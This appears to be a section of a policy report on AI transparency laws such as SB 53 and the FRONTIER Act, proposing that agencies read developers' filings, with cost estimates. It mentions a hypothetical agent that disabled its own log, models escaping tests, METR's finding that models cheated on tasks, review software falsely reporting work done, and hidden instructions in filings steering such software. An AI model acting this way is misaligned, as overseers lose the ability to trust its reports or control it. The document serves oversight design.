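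A tip can reveal what no document contains. If an engineer at Northfield knew the team had checked only two of the eleven days of network traffic, one email could disprove the company's assurance to Cal OES. Employees also know about tests the company canceled and warnings managers ignored, and an auditor who doesn't know about them would struggle to request the records.

SB 53 protects fewer people than its supporters originally wanted. The July 2025 version covered contractors as well as employees, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The law does not protect a contractor who runs safety tests or a sales employee who overhears that a report is false. California's general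 whistleblower law still helps employees who report illegal conduct to the government, but it is less useful when a danger breaks no law, which is quite likely in a field with so few rules.

Tips are also too irregular to replace scheduled reading, because they depend on someone noticing a problem and being willing to risk a career to report it. A quarter without tips could mean that a company is safe or that its staff are afraid to speak up.

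### What only an agency can read

SB 53 gives Cal OES an advantage because developers must send it documents that they can withhold from every other outside reader. An embedded evaluator may see the same material, but only if the company allows it. If developers are complying, Cal OES already has the summaries and can read them without any new power to demand information.

Cal OES can also compare confidential filings from different companies. Suppose Northfield and two competitors each report in the same quarter that an agent wrote false log entries. Each company might treat its own case as a minor oddity, but a reader of all three summaries would suspect a common problem with how developers train or monitor agents. An embedded evaluator usually sees one company at a time. METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, but an evaluator can hardly use one company's secrets to question another.

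The last task is to check confidential filings against whistleblowers' tips. An engineer's tip to the Attorney General that Northfield never checked most of the network traffic becomes much more serious if Northfield told the state the opposite in its latest summary. But the summary goes to Cal OES, and the tip is the only one of the two that SB 53 clearly allows officials to share. The comparison would therefore have to happen at Cal OES, where someone would need to have read the summary.

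## What a minimal review duty would contain, cost and change

A legislature could make that reading mandatory in seven sentences. The clause below is an example for a state law like SB 53. "The office" is whichever agency receives the filings, and the time limits are suggestions.

> A developer shall send the office a copy of every document it publishes under this act. The office shall check each disclosure for completeness within 10 business days of receiving it. The office shall review the substance of each large developer's disclosures at least once a year. It shall review the substance of any incident report, internal-use summary or framework with changed commitments within 45 days. It shall record its conclusions and reasons for each review. A developer shall answer the office's questions in writing within 15 business days. Within 60 days of closing a review, the office shall publish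 the questions and answers, leaving out confidential filings and anything the developer could lawfully redact. Each year the office shall publish how many disclosures of each kind it received, reviewed and had outstanding. The office shall name the officials responsible for this work and recover its cost from large developers.

The clause mainly addresses filings that arrive but go unread, though parts of it also help with missing filings and with filings that an official reads and then ignores. It does not require anyone to test a model, and it gives the office no power to block one.

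| Part | Failure it addresses | What it cannot fix |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Missing or partial filings | Events the law does not make reportable |
| Substantive review, yearly and after certain filings | Unread filings | False statements that fit together |
| Written questions with a deadline | Filings read without follow-up | Misleading answers |
| Published exchange | Filings read without follow-up | Secrecy around confidential filings |
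| Yearly figures | Missing and unread filings | Careless reading |
| Named staff and a fee | Unread filings | A shortage of experts |

### How the parts would work

A clerk with a calendar could do the completeness check. At the start of each quarter, the office would list the filings due from every known large developer. If Northfield, the fictional company whose agent switched off its own log, failed to send its summary, the clerk would notice within days.

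The clerk can confirm only that a company filed something as its internal-use summary, and closer reading could make these summaries worse. SB 53 requires a summary of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company that dislikes the state's questions could carry out fewer assessments. Arnold and Llerena warn of this incentive where a law sets no minimum requirements for assessments. Legislators could weaken the incentive by listing a few required contents and requiring a company that has assessed nothing to explain why.

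Substantive review should happen more often than the SEC's three-year minimum, because a developer can replace its models several times in three years. The greatest danger is that review becomes a formality, with an official who has forty documents waiting pasting the same paragraph into every file. Requiring written reasons makes this easier to catch, because an auditor could pull ten files a year and check whether the reasons refer to anything in the filings. The record should be short, since a thirty-page form would encourage more pasting. It should state what changed since the last review, what was unclear, what the official asked and what nobody checked.

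The office also needs an order of priority for busy weeks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. It would be better to ask first whether the danger is continuing than to rank incidents by the harm they caused, because a ranking by harm would put Northfield's eleven days of missing logs near the bottom. If the same agent is still running with the same access, an official should call Northfield that day, even though the company reported no harm.

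Developers may need some flexibility too. Arnold and Llerena suggest that if reporting quickly would get in the way of fixing the problem, a developer could send a simple notice first and a full report later, or when officials ask for it.

The duty to answer questions would be the biggest change to the existing laws, none of which clearly requires a developer to reply. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face hack would make a good standard first letter. They include what instructions and incentives the agents had, how the agents' safeguards differed from those on public models, how quickly OpenAI warned the people affected, and whether any harm was continuing. Company lawyers will write the answers, and some answers will be evasive, but an official can send those back, and an auditor or whistleblower can later compare them with the facts.

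Publishing the exchange puts some pressure on the company to answer properly, but the company could still advertise the review as official approval. Section 23 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes it unlawful to tell buyers that the SEC has approved a security or found its registration statement accurate. An AI law could copy that ban, and each closing letter could list the claims that nobody had tested.

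#### Protecting sensitive material

A review duty would give more people access to secrets. The state already holds the internal-use summaries, but answers to follow-up questions would give it new material. A letter from Northfield explaining exactly how its agent disabled the log would be more useful to an attacker than the original report. Under SB 53, whose text Counsel Stack reproduces, officials must already weigh such risks before passing reports on.

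The main AI safety bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lets developers restrict their auditors' note-taking and require them to read sensitive material on company premises. As another precaution, a state could apply the same rules to its official for the most dangerous details and let the official take away only a written conclusion. This would slow the work, so the office should use it only for information that would help someone cause harm, not for everything a company would prefer to keep private.

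The model clause does not give the office the redacted parts of a public framework. New York's original RAISE bill would have let the Attorney General read the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would require developers to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything they redact. Adding this requirement would be sensible for a state that can store the copies securely.

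### How many reviewers?

Most of the cost would be salaries. The number of reviewers an office needs is

reviewers = total of (filings × hours for each) ÷ productive hours per reviewer

The figures below are assumptions for a state with about eight large developers. The hours include comparing a filing with earlier ones, writing questions, studying the answers and recording the result.

| Filing | Assumed number a year | Assumed hours each | Total hours |
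|---|---|---|---|
| Framework versions | 16 | 60 | 960 |
| Transparency reports | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Internal-use summaries | 32 | 15 | 480 |
| Incident reports | 20 | 20 | 400 |
| All filings | 108 | | 3,040 |

If a reviewer has 1,500 productive hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, the office needs 3,040 ÷ 1,500, or about two reviewers.

California has published no filing counts that could replace these assumptions. The number of summaries has the firmest basis, because Cal OES gives three months as the standard interval. Using 20 summaries a year, the low end for California, instead of 32 would lower the estimate by only 180 hours.

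The number of incident reports matters much more, and that number depends on how the law defines an incident. In November the Governor of California referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. California's current definition probably excludes most of them. If a wider definition produced 50 reports a year, total review time would rise to 3,640 hours a year, enough work for 2.4 reviewers. 200 reports would raise it to 6,640 hours, enough for about 4.4 reviewers, and incident reports would take up 60% of their time.

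The hours assumed for each filing are the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody has timed this work. If every filing took twice as long, the first estimate would rise to about four reviewers. Having a second person check each review, as the SEC does, might add a quarter to the hours and bring that estimate to 2.5 reviewers. If the office recorded how long its reviews took, it could replace these guesses after a year.

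The closest guide to the cost is Cal OES's request for $618,000 a year and two positions, or $309,000 per position, which includes setting up the filing channels. At that rate, 4.4 reviewers would cost about $1.4 million a year. If eight developers split this equally, each would pay about $170,000, or 0.03% of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Legislators can add such a charge late, as happened in New York, where MultiState found no trace of it in earlier versions of the bill.

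An average also hides busy periods. Two reviewers with 1,500 hours each have about 60 hours a week between them, so three incident reports would fill a week. If all eight developers changed their frameworks in the same month, the reviews would take 480 hours, or eight weeks, and the office would miss its 45-day deadline even if it did nothing else. It could spread the annual reviews across the year, but it couldn't control when companies rewrite their frameworks or have accidents.

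### Expertise and pay

Two reviewers may have time for the work but lack the knowledge it requires. The filings cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, deceptive models and the security of model weights, and few people can judge tests in more than one of these fields. Four part-time specialists might therefore do better than two full-time generalists at about the same cost.

Much of the work doesn't require a leading researcher. A careful reader who knows the field can notice that Northfield promised daily log checks and then missed an eleven-day gap. It is much harder to judge whether a company's test would reveal that a model can help build a biological weapon. The office could employ permanent staff for the general reading and pay outside scientists by the day for the difficult questions.

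The FRONTIER Act would similarly have expert panels on particular catastrophic risks advise Commerce on licensing outside assessors. A state panel would need strict conflict-of-interest rules, because many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or hope to. The state almost certainly can't match what frontier developers pay, but it can offer academics part-time work. It can also offer any specialist access to confidential filings from several rival companies, which no developer can.

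If California, New York and Illinois each hired two reviewers, six people would read largely the same public frameworks. The states could instead divide the companies among themselves and exchange notes on the public documents, leaving each state more time for the confidential filings it can't easily share.

### Reading with AI

AI could do some of the reading. Current models can compare two versions of a framework, list every promise in it and flag any that are missing from a transparency report. Illinois's law and the FRONTIER Act require machine-readable risk summaries in transparency reports, which would make such comparisons easier.

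If AI software halved the time needed for frameworks and transparency reports but saved none on the confidential filings, the first estimate would fall from 3,040 hours to 1,960, or 1.3 reviewers. With 200 incident reports, the number of reviewers would fall from 4.4 to 3.7. The software would therefore save a smaller share of the work when the office was busiest, unless it could also shorten the incident reviews.

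Confidentiality limits which models the office can use. An official who pasted Anthropic's internal-use summary into OpenAI's chatbot would be sending it to a competitor. Using each company's own model would avoid that leak, but the office would then be using the model under review to help with the review. An open-weight model running on the state's own computers would avoid both problems, though it may be less capable than the best commercial models.

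The software might also report work it hadn't done. According to Arnold and Llerena, the nonprofit evaluator METR found that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model asked to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. A model asked to review a 200-page filing could similarly report no contradictions without having checked the filing properly. A developer could also hide instructions in a filing to steer the software.

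Officials should therefore make the software cite a page for every finding, and check the cited pages. This catches false alarms but not omissions, so they should also read a random sample of the pages where the software found nothing. An official should still write and sign the conclusions.

### What the duty would have changed

#### An incident below the threshold

A review duty would have made little difference to the Hugging Face hack, because the state's position was that OpenAI did not have to report it.

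A wider definition of what must be reported would have mattered much more. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI knew by 21 July that its models were responsible, so its report would have been due no later than 24 July. But the bill does not define loss of control, and OpenAI might have argued that a test that got out of hand did not qualify.

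Arguments over what must be reported can last for years. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, and four years later the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

#### A disputed commitment

The duty would have helped more in February 2026, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. An official could have asked OpenAI which models needed those safeguards. OpenAI would have had 15 business days to answer, and under the model clause's deadlines the exchange could have been public by the end of May.

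OpenAI explained its interpretation publicly. Under a review duty, it would have had to give the state an answer on record, and the state could have held the company to that answer at the next release. The official could also have told OpenAI to rewrite the ambiguous passage or explain why it would not. The exchange would not have settled the separate dispute over how autonomous the model was.

#### A framework quietly weakened

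Suppose Northfield's framework promises that staff will check agent logs "every day", and the next version changes this to "regularly". SB 53 allows the change, as Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out. Northfield would have to justify the change only if it was material, and Northfield could decide that it was just a clarification.

An official with both versions could find the change in minutes using ordinary document-comparison software. A general similarity score would not help, because replacing "every day" with "regularly" in a 10,000-word framework would leave the cosine similarity between the two versions above 0.999 out of 1. The official needs a line-by-line comparison and enough knowledge to see that this two-word change matters more than a rewritten introduction.

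The comparison also requires the old version, which Northfield might have removed from its website, so the model clause makes developers send copies of what they publish. The official could then ask whether staff still check the logs daily and, if not, what has replaced the checks. Northfield might have a good answer, such as software that monitors the logs continuously. The public can see a bad answer, but the official can't make Northfield restore its promise of daily checks.

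### The federal proposals

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill, now H.R. 9925, as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

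The bill would close the most important gap in the state laws by requiring a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review every report that developers submit through its confidential channels, including those on risks from internal use. It still falls short of the model clause in several ways.

| Part of the duty | What the FRONTIER Act provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | Commerce may prescribe forms and procedures | A duty to check filings by a fixed date |
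| Substantive review | Commerce must review developers' incident and internal-use reports | A deadline, and a duty to read frameworks and transparency reports |
| Written questions | Very large developers must answer their outside assessors within 14 days | A general duty to answer Commerce |
| Published exchange | Developers publish redacted audit and assessment reports | Commerce's own questions and conclusions |
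| Yearly figures | From 2028, anonymized information on incidents that Commerce has reviewed | Filings received and outstanding |
| Staff and funding | A named senior official, and fees that cover registration | A dedicated source of money for reading |

The missing review deadline is odd, because the bill sets deadlines for officials elsewhere. If the Attorney General complains that a company has redacted too much of an assessment report, the Under Secretary must review the redaction within 30 days. But the Under Secretary could take a year to review a report that a model had escaped its developer's control, because no deadline applies.

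The bill relies mainly on outside assessors to review the largest companies. A developer counts as "very large" if, over the previous three years, it had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such a developer would have to hire a licensed organization to judge, at least every six months, whether its framework and practices are adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that this keeps the rules flexible, because Congress does not have to write detailed technical standards into law. The requirement would also provide expert readers whom Commerce might struggle to hire.

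Commerce would still need to read the assessors' reports. The bill protects licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted this protection in an earlier draft of the bill. The main penalty for a careless assessor would therefore be losing its license, and Commerce can revoke a license only if someone notices the poor work. Under the bill, every assessment report goes to the Under Secretary, but no one is expressly required to review it.

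#### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, relies even more on outside evaluators to do the close reading. They would register with Commerce, could accept payment from the developer if it did not depend on the result, and would have to report an imminent risk to the government within 72 hours, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026) reported that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the draft also requires developers to test their most powerful models and tell the public what they find.

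That could work if the evaluators were good and independent, but the draft does little to ensure this. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that Commerce might never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. An official who regularly read their reports could at least spot lenient evaluators. Hashim does say the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

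The draft would also make it hard for the government to act on a warning. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. In June, Anthropic had taken the stronger public position that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should be able to block dangerous deployments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic's June framework also proposed fines linked to a company's global revenue.

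Both federal bills would override much of state law on frontier AI. Anthropic has called its wording on this point "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a state could not impose new duties on developers in these areas, so it could not require Northfield to answer its questions. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal incident and internal-use reports, but the bill does not require them to read them either.

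#### When the reviewer runs out of time

Under OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to evaluate models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. If CAISI had too few staff to meet its deadlines, models could be released before their evaluations were complete. The Institute for Security and Technology concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

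The model clause avoids this problem because no release depends on the review. If the office misses a deadline, the developer gains nothing and the filing stays on the outstanding list until someone reads it. This also makes the clause weaker, because a dangerous model could be on sale for weeks before an official opened the documents about it.

### Reading without the power to act

A review duty could inform officials without giving them much power to act. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk, even one it has identified itself. Arnold and Llerena warned that if reports stay within a state agency with limited authority, society bears the cost of reporting but misses most of the benefit.

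Newsom's November recommendations would give California much stronger powers. Companies would need verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. To extend the restrictions, the Secretary would have to set out their factual basis in writing. Officials who had read the developer's filings all year would already have much of that evidence, rather than having to find it during the emergency while the developer's lawyers challenged the order.

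Even without new powers, a California official who read the disclosures carefully could give the Attorney General grounds to sue a company that had broken its own framework. The official would still lack clear authority to pass on evidence from an internal-use summary, but adding these summaries to the list of documents that Cal OES may share would take only one more sentence.
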